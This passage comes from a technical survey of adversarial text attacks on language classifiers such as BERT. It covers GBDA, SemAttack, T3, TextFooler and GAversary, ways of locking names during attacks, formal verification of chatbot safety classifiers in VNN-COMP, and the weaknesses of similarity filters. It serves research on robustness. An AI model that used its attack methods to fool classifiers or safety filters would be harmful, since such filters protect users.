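At a temperature of 1, the average fools the classifier, but the drawn word, "fine", does not. This is a milder form of the rounding problem. Lowering the temperature brings the average closer to the drawn word but makes the gradients less smooth. The published code for the attack, Facebook's *whitebox_attack.py*, doesn't set a temperature, so it uses the software library's default of 1.

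GBDA deals with the remaining gap by sampling up to 100 texts after the optimisation and stopping at the first one that the model gets wrong. Before testing each sample, it converts the tokens to ordinary text and splits that text into tokens again, because the new tokens may differ from the originals. For example, the tokens "jui" and "cy" spell "juicy", which the tokenizer may split into "juic" and "y". Such mismatches affected about 2% of tokens.

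The full objective has three terms:

L(Θ) = E[ℓ(π̃)] + λ_lm × NLL(π̃) + λ_sim × (1 − R(x, π̃))

E is the average over random draws of the weights. The attack term is

ℓ = max(f_y − max f_i + κ, 0)

which equals SemAttack's g plus the constant κ, so the two attacks push the classifier in the same way. NLL is the text's negative log-likelihood under a language model, which rises with perplexity and so penalises disfluent text. R is BERTScore, which matches each original token with the most similar one in the new text and gives rare tokens more weight.

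SemAttack enforces its limits through the lists, whereas GBDA allows any token and only penalises poor choices. Guo and colleagues found that lowering λ_sim made the changes more aggressive, but the resulting texts fooled other models in fewer attempts.

### What GBDA achieved

The best-known figure comes from the text of the paper's first version, in which GBDA cut BERT's accuracy on AG News from 94.2% to 2.5%, while BERT-Attack left it at 10.6%. The table in that version lists the starting accuracy as 95.1%. In the published version, accuracy falls from 95.1% to 3.5%.

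That comparison favours GBDA, which used BERT's gradients, whereas BERT-Attack used only BERT's output probabilities. In a fairer test, Guo and colleagues optimised Θ against GPT-2 and then tried up to 1,000 of the resulting texts on BERT, using only BERT's labels.

| BERT's accuracy (%) | Before | GBDA, with gradients | GBDA, via GPT-2 | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
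| AG News | 95.1 | 3.5 | 8.8 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 13.0 |
| Yelp | 97.3 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 12.0 |
| IMDB | 93.0 | 1.8 | 8.5 | 11.4 | 13.6 | 24.0 |
| MNLI matched, hypothesis altered | 84.6 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 7.9 | 9.6 | 25.4 |
| MNLI matched, premise altered | 84.6 | 11.3 | 10.8 | 11.9 | 25.3 | 36.2 |

On AG News, GBDA's lead over BERT-Attack shrinks from 7.1 points to 1.8. GBDA still leads on every row, and on AG News it needed about half as many queries (107 against 213). On Yelp and MNLI, going through GPT-2 worked better than using BERT's own gradients, probably because the GPT-2 version had ten times as many draws and made larger changes. On Yelp, the altered texts had an average similarity to the originals of 0.83 via GPT-2 and 0.94 with BERT's gradients.

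According to the published abstract, GBDA's changes were about as hard to perceive as those of earlier attacks, in both human and automatic evaluations. A change that is hard to notice can still alter what the text says, as in some of the samples in the first version. One MNLI premise says that pesticide concentrations should not exceed certain official values "where available". GBDA replaced "no" with "varying" in the hypothesis "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water". The model's answer changed from contradiction to entailment, which is arguably correct for the new sentence.

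A news sample has a similar fault. GBDA changed a report on the "PC Market" and the number of "personal computers" into one on the "PC Index" and "personal consumers", and the classifier's label changed from science to business. Many readers would agree with the new label. Every name in the report stayed the same, so a rule that keeps names fixed would not have prevented this.

### Locking a name in each attack

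Penalties for disfluency and dissimilarity do not reliably keep names unchanged. In another of Guo and colleagues' samples, the European Commission is about to approve "accession talks with Turkey". GBDA changed this to "accession talks with Barcelona", which is fluent but false, and changed "European Commission" to "eurozone Union".

The SemAttack paper describes no rule about names either, so its contextual lists might well offer one country in place of another.

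Both methods nevertheless have an obvious place to add a lock on names. The locks described here are derived from the formulas, and neither paper uses them for names. In SemAttack, the list at a name's position can be reduced to the name itself, S_i = {x_i}, so that rounding always returns the name, however the gradient changes the embedding. It also makes sense to hold e*_i at zero there, so that no computation is spent on a word that cannot change. Unlike CGDTest's soft penalty, this lock cannot be overridden by a large classifier gradient.

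To keep a name unchanged in GBDA, one fixes the row at its position so that the original token has probability 1 and every other token has 0. Facebook's code already does something close to this. After each gradient calculation, it zeroes the gradients at a list of "forbidden" positions, which covers the special tokens at the ends of the text and, for MNLI, the sentence that is not under attack. Adding the positions of names to this list would take a line or two of code.

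But freezing a row does not fix its token. Each row starts at zero except for the original token, which starts at 12 or 15. The original token's probability is then

e^15 / (e^15 + 30,521) = 99.1%

or 84.2% with a starting value of 12. "Barack Obama toured the UK" has three name tokens, assuming one token per word. Even at the higher starting value, each draw would change at least one of them about 2.8% of the time, and over 100 draws the chance of at least one change is about 94%. The program keeps the first draw that fools the classifier, so it would tend to select the very draws in which a supposedly locked name had changed.

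For MNLI, the code avoids this by replacing the tokens it sampled for the unattacked sentence with the original ones. Doing the same for names would keep them exactly as written.

The same locks can make either attack names-only:

| | Names-fixed | Names-only |
|---|---|---|
| SemAttack | a name's list holds only that name | every other word's list holds only that word, and a name's list holds names of the same type |
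| GBDA | a name's rows allow only its own tokens | all other rows allow only their own tokens, and a name's rows allow only tokens of suitable names |

*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) objects that methods working in embedding space "offer limited control over individual token-level substitutions". Lists and fixed rows answer much of that objection because they determine exactly which positions may change and what may go there. Names of several tokens are still difficult because GBDA draws each token independently, so it could combine "New" from "New York" with "Kong" from "Hong Kong". GBDA also cannot add or remove tokens, so, like CGDTest, it can only replace a name with one that has the same number of tokens.

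### T3: letting a trained decoder write the words

A third way to turn vectors back into text is to train a decoder. *T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) encodes a sentence along its grammatical tree, shifts the encoding by gradient descent, and uses a decoder to write a new sentence along the same tree. During the search, the decoder's output is a softmax with a falling temperature. At the end, the decoder picks the most probable word at each node.

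T3 adds a sentence to the original text without editing the rest, so every original fact stays in place. To attack the question "Who ended the series in 1989?", it starts from "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989" and arrives at "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988". With that sentence at the end of the passage, BERT outputs "Donald Trump" instead of Jonathan Powell, the answer given in the passage.

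Here the paper itself locks a name, "Donald Trump", which the decoder might otherwise replace. A switch at those positions discards the decoder's words and inserts the original ones. Locking words makes the attack weaker. BERT normally answered 81.2% of the questions exactly right. That fell to 29.3% when the attack could also choose the words of the false answer, but only to 43.2% when they were fixed. The two versions also have different goals, since one needs BERT to pick a certain position in the text and the other a certain answer, but Wang and colleagues likewise attribute the gap to the attack having less freedom when the words are fixed.

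A group of 533 crowd workers did the tasks with and without the added sentences. Their score on the questions fell from 91.0 to 82.9 for the version that shifts individual words. Most of their wrong answers were not the planted ones, so the added sentences seem to have distracted people more than they deceived them.

### Fluent swaps and gradient-guided swaps

Gradients point to the tokens that most disrupt the model's prediction, and these often make no sense in the sentence. When Guo and colleagues removed the fluency term from GBDA, "accession talks" became "accessrage negotiations".

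Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin found the same contrast in newer models in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026). They attacked retrievers and rerankers, which find and rank passages for a search query, and reward models, which score chatbots' answers. One attack chose swaps using HotFlip's gradients, while the other took them from a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from context as BERT does. The table gives success rates against models without special training, with the average number of steps in brackets, counting a failed attack as 512 steps.

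| Target | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-language-model swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 100% (16) | 100% (34) |
| Reranker | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) |
| Reward model | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |

Tamber and colleagues describe the gradient-guided texts as "nonsensical and inconsistent" and the others as much more readable. They give examples to support this impression but did not have people rate the texts. The table also shows that using gradients does not always take fewer steps, since the masked language model needed about half as many against the reward model.

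An altered passage can stay readable and still lose its original meaning. In one example, two attacks altered a passage about trees until a retriever ranked it first for a query on whether caffeine is a narcotic. The gradient-guided version contains phrases such as "elusive roots handcuffs the beat". The masked language model's version is mostly grammatical, but by the end it is about rats craving coffee. Neither attack required the passage to stay about trees, and choosing words that a language model predicts will fit a sentence does not ensure that it will.

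## What a region of embedding space contains: verification of language classifiers

The attacks described so far search for one text that a model gets wrong, but such a text may still exist when the search fails. Verification aims to prove that a region contains no such input. For a language classifier, the region is usually a shape in embedding space around a sentence, and the proof shows that the classifier gives the same answer at every point inside it. The region has infinitely many points, so software cannot test them one by one.

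### How software proves an answer for a whole region

Suppose a classifier receives two numbers, x₁ between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. It computes

h = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = x₁ − h

and answers "yes" if the score is above 0.3. (The step that replaces negative values with 0 is called a ReLU, and most of the networks in this field consist of many such steps.)

The quickest method, interval bound propagation, carries the ranges through each step. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so h lies between 0 and 0.3, and the score is at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. This bound is below 0.3, so the method proves nothing. The bound is too low because it uses x₁ = 0.5 in one place and 0.7 in another.

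Splitting the problem at the ReLU removes the contradiction. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the score equals x₂, which is at least 0.4. Otherwise it equals x₁, which is at least 0.5. The answer is therefore "yes" throughout the region. This method, called branch and bound, can double the number of cases at every ReLU, so it is much slower.

A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample. An incomplete one may fail to do either.

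### Boxes around a sentence and its rewrites

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) applied such proofs to two tasks where a wrong answer could do harm. The R-U-A-Robot dataset has 6,800 queries, half of which ask, or may be asking, whether the user is talking to a machine. The Medical dataset has 2,917 queries, of which 1,417 ask for medical advice that a chatbot may have to withhold. In this study, Sentence-BERT encodes each query as a single vector of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the vector.

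The simplest region is a cube, which lets each of the 30 numbers move up or down by the same amount and takes no account of language. The alternative is to rewrite the sentence several times, embed the rewrites and draw the smallest box that contains them all. If v_kj is the j-th number in the embedding of the k-th rewrite, the j-th number can lie anywhere from min_k v_kj to max_k v_kj.

Some rewrites contain typos, such as "Are you a robt?" Others delete, repeat or reorder words, or change the verb. Casadio and colleagues used two language models, Polyjuice and Vicuna, to rewrite whole sentences. None of the rules concerns names.

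A box fits loosely around the points. Their convex hull is the tightest convex shape that contains them, but the work of computing it for p points in m dimensions grows as p^(m/2). For seven versions of a sentence in 30 dimensions, that is 7^15, or about 4.7 trillion. Casadio and colleagues instead rotated the axes to follow the data before drawing the boxes.

They propose three measures:

- Verifiability is the share of regions in which the verifier proves that the classifier always gives the intended answer.
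- Generalisability is the share of a large set of rewrites whose embeddings fall inside any of the regions.
- Embedding error is the share of regions that contain at least one sentence of another class.

The table gives the first two for a classifier trained in the ordinary way and checked with ERAN, an incomplete verifier. The boxes come from word-level rewrites for the robot questions and from Polyjuice for the medical ones.

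| Regions | Robot: proved | Robot: rewrites inside | Medical: proved | Medical: rewrites inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes with sides of 0.01 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes with sides of 0.1 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around rewrites | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One box for the whole class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

The smallest cubes look excellent if one reports only the proofs. On the medical queries, however, they contain just 10 of 11,209 rewrites.

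The boxes do better than the larger cubes on both measures. Their advantage seems to come from their shape, since their average volume on the medical queries is about 200 times that of the cubes, though a few very large boxes may dominate that average. ERAN overstates the advantage. With Marabou, a complete verifier, the medical figures rise to 37.96% for the cubes and 61.57% for the boxes.

Generalisability also includes rewrites in regions for which the verifier found no proof, so the share of rewrites covered by a proof must be much lower than the 47.67% for the robot questions. Some of the test rewrites come from the same rules that produced the boxes, which favours the boxes over the cubes.

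Training can make more regions provable. Casadio and colleagues compared two ways of using the rewrites. One adds them to the training data. The other uses gradients to find the point in each box where the classifier does worst, and trains on that point.

| Regions proved by Marabou | Robot, word-level boxes | Medical, Polyjuice boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.69% | 61.57% |
| Word-level or Polyjuice rewrites added to the data | 11.30% | 38.22% |
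| Training on the worst points in the boxes | 45.12% | 82.24% |

The second method probably works better because the proof must cover every point in the box, while the rewrites are only a few of those points. On the last medical classifier, another verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 88.41% of the boxes, so at least some of the properties that Marabou failed to prove there were true.

A classifier can have a high verifiability score without being useful, since one that outputs "yes" for every input would pass every proof. With a larger encoder, training on the boxes raised the share of robot questions the classifier detected from 87.29% to 99.80%, but lowered the share of its "yes" outputs that were correct from 96.74% to 60.18%.

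### The embedding gap

Most vectors in an embedding space are not the embedding of any sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. They also use the term when an encoder places sentences with different meanings close together.

Volume helps to explain why a region can be wide and still contain almost no text. Suppose all embeddings lie in a cube with sides of length 1, and a verifier proves the answer for a smaller cube inside it. The smaller cube's share of the volume is its side length raised to the power of the number of dimensions:

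| Side length | 2 dimensions | 30 dimensions | 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.042 | 7 × 10^−36 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 9.3 × 10^−10 | 6 × 10^−232 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10^−30 | 10^−768 |

In 30 dimensions, a region half as wide as the whole space in every direction has less than a billionth of the space's volume. If a billion sentences were spread evenly through the space, the region would contain about one.

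Real sentences are spread unevenly through the embedding space. Together, the cubes with sides of 0.1 around the robot questions occupy about 5 × 10^−23 of the box that encloses the training data, yet they contain 38.47% of the rewrites, because a rewrite is usually embedded near its original. Shrinking the sides to 0.01 divides each cube's volume by 10^30 but divides the share of rewrites inside the cubes by only about 20. Volume explains why nearly all of a region is empty, but measuring how much text the region contains requires counting sentences.

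A proof about a box can fail because of points in it that are not the embedding of any sentence. A box around the 30-number embeddings of seven versions of a sentence has 2^30 corners, more than a billion. One corner may combine the lowest first number, from a version with a typing error, with the highest second number, from a version with the words reordered. If the classifier gives the wrong answer at that corner, the verifier correctly rejects the box, even if no sentence has that embedding.

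A region may also contain the wrong sentences. Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which leaves out the question of whether the listener is human. If the embedding of the new sentence lies in a verified box, the classifier is guaranteed to label it as if that question were still there.

Such rewrites are common. Two annotators compared 290 rewrites with their originals, including 50 by Vicuna from each collection. They judged that the original label was still correct for 78% and 70%, respectively, of Vicuna's rewrites of robot questions, and for 88% and 74% of its medical rewrites. They often disagreed about which rewrites kept the label, with an intraclass correlation of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement.

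The harm from a misplaced sentence depends on what the proof is for. If the region is meant to contain questions about being a machine, the chatbot will sometimes say it is a machine when nobody asked. If the region is meant to contain harmless requests, a dangerous request inside it is guaranteed to pass the filter. Embedding error measures this risk only on sentences that someone has collected, so an error of zero does not prove that the region contains no misplaced sentences.

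### A region for names

The constraints on names are hard to express with Sentence-BERT, because no part of a sentence's vector encodes only the name. One could embed many versions of a sentence with different names and draw a box around their vectors, but the box might also include sentences where other words had changed.

An encoding with a separate slot for each token, such as a padded table of embeddings, allows an exact definition. Let N again be the positions of the names, and let B_i be a box around the embeddings of the words allowed in slot i:

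Names-only region: x'_i = x_i for every i outside N, and x'_i is in B_i for every i in N.

Names-fixed region: x'_i = x_i for every i in N and every padding slot, and x'_i is in B_i for every other i.

With "is", "scum" and the padding locked in the tweet "Dave is scum" from the CGDTest example, the toy classifier's score is 2a₁ − a₂ + 0.92, where a₁ and a₂ are the two numbers that encode the name. The classifier labels the tweet "offensive" if the score is above 1.2.

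"Dave" is at (0.9, 0.2) and "Mary" is at (0.4, 0.4). The lowest score in the smallest box containing both is 1.32, at (0.4, 0.4). This proves that the classifier labels the tweet offensive with either name, and with any other name in the box.

Suppose we add "Omar" at (0.6, 0.8). The tweet with this name also scores 1.32, so the classifier is right about all three names. But the larger box includes the point (0.4, 0.8), where the score is only 0.92, so the proof fails even though none of the names is at that point.

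With three candidate names, running the classifier on all three tweets is simpler and more accurate than using a box. A box becomes useful when there are too many combinations to test. For example, a text with three names and 1,000 candidates for each has a billion versions, and a single proof could cover them all.

The proof would not cover names outside the box or names with a different number of tokens, and it would not show that the constant answer is correct. When the right label depends on the name, as in the Chernobyl example and most factual claims, a proof that the classifier's answer never changes would show that the classifier is wrong for some names.

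A proof that keeps names fixed has the opposite weakness. Jia and colleagues' method already computes bounds from sets of allowed words, so it could keep names fixed. But if the box for "toured" also contains "fled", the proof guarantees the same answer for "Barack Obama toured the UK" and "Barack Obama fled the UK", which are different claims.

With a contextual encoding, neither region works as intended, because replacing one word also changes the vectors in the locked slots. The region must instead surround the token embeddings that enter the language model, and the proof must cover the whole model.

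### Language benchmarks in VNN-COMP

Nagisetty and colleagues noted in 2023 that the tools in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, could not accept language properties. The competition has since added a language benchmark called safeNLP, which appears in the results of *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). It is the only text benchmark that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

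Casadio and three colleagues built safeNLP from the same two collections of queries. Each of its 1,080 problems has a classifier and a box around a sentence's rewrites. A tool has 20 seconds to prove or refute that the classifier gives the intended answer throughout the box. It earns 10 points for a correct result and loses 150 for an incorrect one. The table shows five of the 13 tools from 2026.

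| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Incorrect | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 418 | 662 | 0 | 10,800 |
| Vibecheck | 418 | 662 | 0 | 10,800 |
| PyRAT | 387 | 660 | 0 | 10,470 |
| SuperSimple | 161 | 662 | 0 | 8,230 |
| NeuralSAT | 390 | 573 | 86 | −3,270 |

Two tools solved every problem, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best tools. One of them, Vibecheck, is largely the work of a language model. Its developers created it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

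SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a gradient search and then computes bounds without splitting into cases. It found all 662 counterexamples but fewer than half of the proofs. So on this benchmark, a failed gradient search always meant that the property was true, but confirming this required the stronger verifiers.

The classifiers failed on 662 of the boxes (61%), even though their training had targeted the worst points in such boxes. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, which the organisers check by running it through the classifier. They don't look for a sentence with that embedding, so the result doesn't show that 662 sentences fool the classifiers.

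The classifiers are also tiny, each with 30 inputs, 128 hidden units and two outputs, or 4,226 parameters in total. The encoder has about 22 million parameters, but it runs beforehand and is not part of the proof.

A proof about names in a per-token encoding would have to include the language model. The competition's closest benchmark uses image classifiers built on small transformers, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, proved 123 of the benchmark's 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. No other tool found a counterexample, but the competition has no other way to detect a false proof.

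Randomised smoothing already works on models as large as BERT. It runs the classifier on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. Its guarantee applies to this voting procedure, not to the original classifier, and has a small probability of being wrong.

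## Whether similarity scores notice a changed name

TextFooler, BAE and many other attacks have no rule about names and rely on a similarity threshold to preserve meaning. The threshold protects a name only if changing that name lowers the score enough for the attack to reject the change.

### One word in twenty

The simplest way to embed a sentence is to add up the embeddings of its words. Suppose the sentence has n words, every word's embedding has length 1, and the words are unrelated, so that the cosine between any two is 0. The sum s then has a squared length of n. If an attack replaces one word with another unrelated word, the new sum s' has the same length and still shares n − 1 words with the old one. The similarity is therefore

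cos(s, s') = (n − 1) / n

A 20-word sentence with one word changed keeps a similarity of 0.95. The formula doesn't depend on which word changed or what replaced it, so replacing a name with any unrelated name gives the same score as replacing it with "Tuesday".

Real scores are usually higher, for two reasons. First, names of the same type tend to have similar embeddings. If the new word has a cosine of c with the old one, the score becomes (n − 1 + c) / n, which is 0.99 for 20 words and c = 0.8. If "Melbourne" and "Sydney" had that cosine, and "toured" and "visited" did too, either swap would give a score of 0.99, although only the first makes a true report false. Second, word embeddings tend to point in partly the same direction. If every pair of different words had a cosine of 0.2, an arbitrary swap in the 20-word sentence would give 0.992 instead of 0.95.

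Longer texts allow even more replacements. With unrelated words and a similarity threshold of 0.9, an attack could replace 28 words of a 280-word film review. The calculation applies almost directly to RewritingSampler, whose acceptance rule compares sums of word embeddings. Its strict threshold for news and reviews was 0.95.

### Learned encoders react to names, but not only to names

Most attacks use an encoder trained to embed whole sentences, which may give some words more weight than others. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) measured how changing names affects the embeddings from 14 such encoders. The study took short plot summaries of films and books and made 20 versions of each, replacing the name of every person and country with a random one and keeping the other words the same. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of two versions of the same plot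 ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, depending on the encoder.

If names made up 15 of a summary's 200 words, the simple sum would give a similarity of 0.925, so these encoders seem to weight names more heavily than the average word. But the versions differed in every name, and the names came from many cultures. An attacker may need to change only one name, and can replace it with a close neighbour.

A similarity score that changes sharply when a name changes is also of limited use if other changes move it just as much. In Manchanda and Shivaswamy's opening example, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. They compared this with a paraphrase about a man called Jelani and with a story in which Alejandro tracks the bird and eats it. Thirteen of the 14 encoders rated the story in which Alejandro eats the bird as more similar to the original than the paraphrase. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large,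 that story scored 0.808 and the paraphrase 0.741.

Manchanda and Shivaswamy call this a bias because they want to compare plots. Someone who wants to keep names fixed would want the new name to lower the score, as it did, but the bird would still be a concern.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an even starker example, a 44-word sentence saying that additional funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

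### What people thought of the accepted rewrites

Morris and colleagues used crowd workers to test whether published thresholds preserve meaning. They sampled 100 successful rewrites for each combination of attack and dataset, where the attacks were TextFooler and Alzantot and colleagues' GeneticAttack. Ten workers saw each rewrite beside the original, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning.

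Morris and colleagues set 4, "agree", as the minimum, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. They point out that the wording of the question matters, because people asked how "similar" two texts are tend to give high ratings to texts that share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Cosine similarity has much the same weakness.

This design could have caught a changed name, unlike many other human evaluations. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), for instance, had crowd workers rate the sentiment and naturalness of each rewrite. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) counts a rewrite as valid if people see the same property of interest in it as in the original, so it could miss a changed name, as could the validity test of LLM-Attack.

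Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules until the judges agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between an old word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum for the whole text at 0.98, measured with a BERT-based encoder, and added a grammar checker. The average rating rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on MR, but the attack now rarely succeeded. They also removed one rule at a time to see which mattered.

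| Attack success rate (%) | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, original | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| All stricter rules | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Without the whole-text threshold | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 44.4 |
| Without the word threshold | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 | 82.7 |

The word threshold restricted the attack most. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, even though every rewrite still had to score at least 0.98 as a whole. That fits the calculation above, where a threshold of 0.98 allows five unrelated words in a 280-word text. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the rate was nearly as high on MNLI, where the attacked sentences are short.

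Any protection for names would therefore have to come mainly from the word threshold. To choose the threshold of 0.9, Morris and colleagues asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, then averaged the answers for word pairs with similar cosines. They don't report separate results for names. TextFooler's embeddings are adjusted for synonyms and antonyms, but most names have neither, so the adjustment probably does little to separate one city's name from another's.

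Their published samples include one changed name. A review of Neil LaBute's film *Possession*, printed in lower case, praises a trick that he pulls off "in possession". TextFooler changed this to "in property", which is a reasonable synonym for the ordinary noun but makes no sense as the film's title. The attack on this review failed under the stricter rules.

### How many of the synonyms are synonyms

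*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examines the replaced words. It begins with PWWS, an attack by Ren and colleagues that takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups them by sense. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, so "commend" can replace it. "Urge" is a synonym for another sense of "recommend", so "I highly urge it" is wrong.

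PWWS replaced 26,600 words in 4,140 successful rewrites of news items. Of the replacements, 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense and 75.4% were synonyms in a wrong sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word. These shares are approximate because software identified the sense of each original word, a task such software often gets wrong.

Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in TextFooler's embeddings, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 in a wrong sense and 1.55 other forms of the word. The remaining 27 or so were none of these. BERT's suggestions were worse, and occasionally included antonyms. Some of the 27 may be acceptable substitutes that WordNet does not list, but this group would also contain most name swaps.

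An attack can start from a poor list of candidates if its filters remove the bad ones. Chiang and Lee therefore tested how well the cosine between two words separates synonyms with the right sense from other replacements. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for random guessing.

| Right-sense synonyms compared with | Area under the curve |
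|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter easily rejects antonyms and random words but is little better than guessing at rejecting wrong senses. The last row shows that other forms of a word tend to score higher than its true synonyms, so raising the threshold removes the synonyms first. This casts doubt on the stricter version of TextFooler. Chiang and Lee found that its rewrites often just put a verb in the wrong form, such as "recommends" for "recommend". The grammar checker should have caught these errors, but it reported only 0.97 errors per news item when Chiang and Lee deliberately put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into a wrong form.

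Whole-text similarity was worse at separating good replacements from bad ones. Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words in each news item and compared the result with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, with a window of about 15 words, as in TextFooler. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did. Even when the replacements were random common words, the score stayed above roughly 0.80, while attacks often set the minimum similarity at about 0.85 or lower.

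Chiang and Lee did not test name swaps separately. A filter that accepts many random words is unlikely to reject a name of the same type as the original, because such a name resembles the original much more closely than a random word does.

### Attacking the similarity model

Similarity models are neural networks, so they have adversarial examples too. In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, Morris (2020) gives an example whose premise describes two bearded men sitting side by side. Changing the hypothesis from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down" leaves the two versions with a similarity of 0.93 under the Universal Sentence Encoder. The inference model correctly changes its answer from entailment to contradiction, but an ordinary attack would still count this as a success because the answer changed and the similarity was high.

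Morris calls such a rewrite a second-order adversarial example because the mistake is made by the model meant to check the meaning. To find more, he attacked the similarity models directly. The attack had to replace at least three words with antonyms while keeping the similarity above a threshold, and it excluded words that were too improbable in context according to GPT-2. He compared the results with those of an ordinary attack that replaces words with WordNet synonyms to fool a classifier.

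Ordinary adversarial examples were more than twice as common as second-order ones at every threshold. Morris concludes that most of the examples found by attacks may be real mistakes by the classifier. This result is the best evidence for similarity scores, but it has two weaknesses. First, Morris counted every success of the synonym attack as a real mistake without having people check the rewrites. Chiang and Lee later found that three-quarters of another attack's WordNet replacements had the wrong sense. Second, many short sentences don't contain three words with antonyms, so the attack on the similarity model had fewer chances to succeed.

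Names have no antonyms either, so this attack could not change them. A version for names would be easy to build. It would replace as many names as possible with others of the same type while keeping the similarity score above the threshold, and it would have many more options for each word than an attack limited to antonyms.

Morris also compared the Universal Sentence Encoder with BERTScore. The encoder was the better filter against antonyms in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. On PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words, BERTScore did better, but neither did well. The probability that a true paraphrase scored higher than a false one was 0.662 for BERTScore and 0.608 for the encoder, while random scoring would give 0.5.

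Changing one word affects the similarity score less as a text grows, which is why some attacks compare only a window of about 15 words around each change. In the simple calculation, replacing one word in that window with an unrelated word gives a score of 14/15, or about 0.93, however long the full text is. A threshold of 0.95 would reject that change but accept any replacement whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.25, so it would probably accept one city's name in place of another.

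### Proper nouns in the attacks of 2026

These problems persist in recent work. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), who propose *RTD-Guard* to detect altered texts, still treat TextFooler, PWWS and BAE as state-of-the-art attacks.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) introduces GAversary, an attack that keeps a population of altered texts, each stored as a list of word replacements. In every generation, it favours the texts that come closest to fooling the classifier, combines their replacements at random and adds new ones. Candidate replacements come from the adjusted embeddings that TextFooler uses. Any word except a stopword may change, with no limit on similarity.

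Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with BAE and with A2T, an attack that uses gradients to choose which words to replace. The table shows the results of the three attacks on BERT.

| | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR: accuracy after attack (84.2% before) | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% |
| MR: words changed | 13.7% | 12.0% | 20.7% |
| MR: average similarity | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| AG News: accuracy after attack (95.1% before) | 81.6% | 82.9% | 73.2% |
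| AG News: words changed | 7.3% | 7.7% | 12.3% |
| AG News: average similarity | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

GAversary changed many more words than the other attacks, but its similarity scores were only slightly lower.

When Singh and colleagues read the rewrites, they found that all three attacks had replaced proper nouns and abbreviations, such as changing "Melbourne" to other Australian cities. BAE and A2T both check similarity with a sentence encoder, but this did not prevent the replacements. Singh and colleagues explain that such names have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts, but "are not interchangeable". They suggest named entity recognition as a remedy for future work. LLM-Attack had already used it in 2023.

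The GAversary paper doesn't count how many names changed, and some changes are easy to overlook. In a report on a bill about space tourism, A2T changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday", which the paper calls a factual change. GAversary changed the headline "Congress Passes Bill" to "Senate Passes Bill", which the paper calls subtle. But the Senate is one of the two chambers of Congress, so this is a factual change too.

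Most of these swaps leave the correct label unchanged, so they can still expose mistakes by the classifier. But a similarity score is not enough reason to say that the changed text has the same meaning as the original.

### Swapped names and translation metrics

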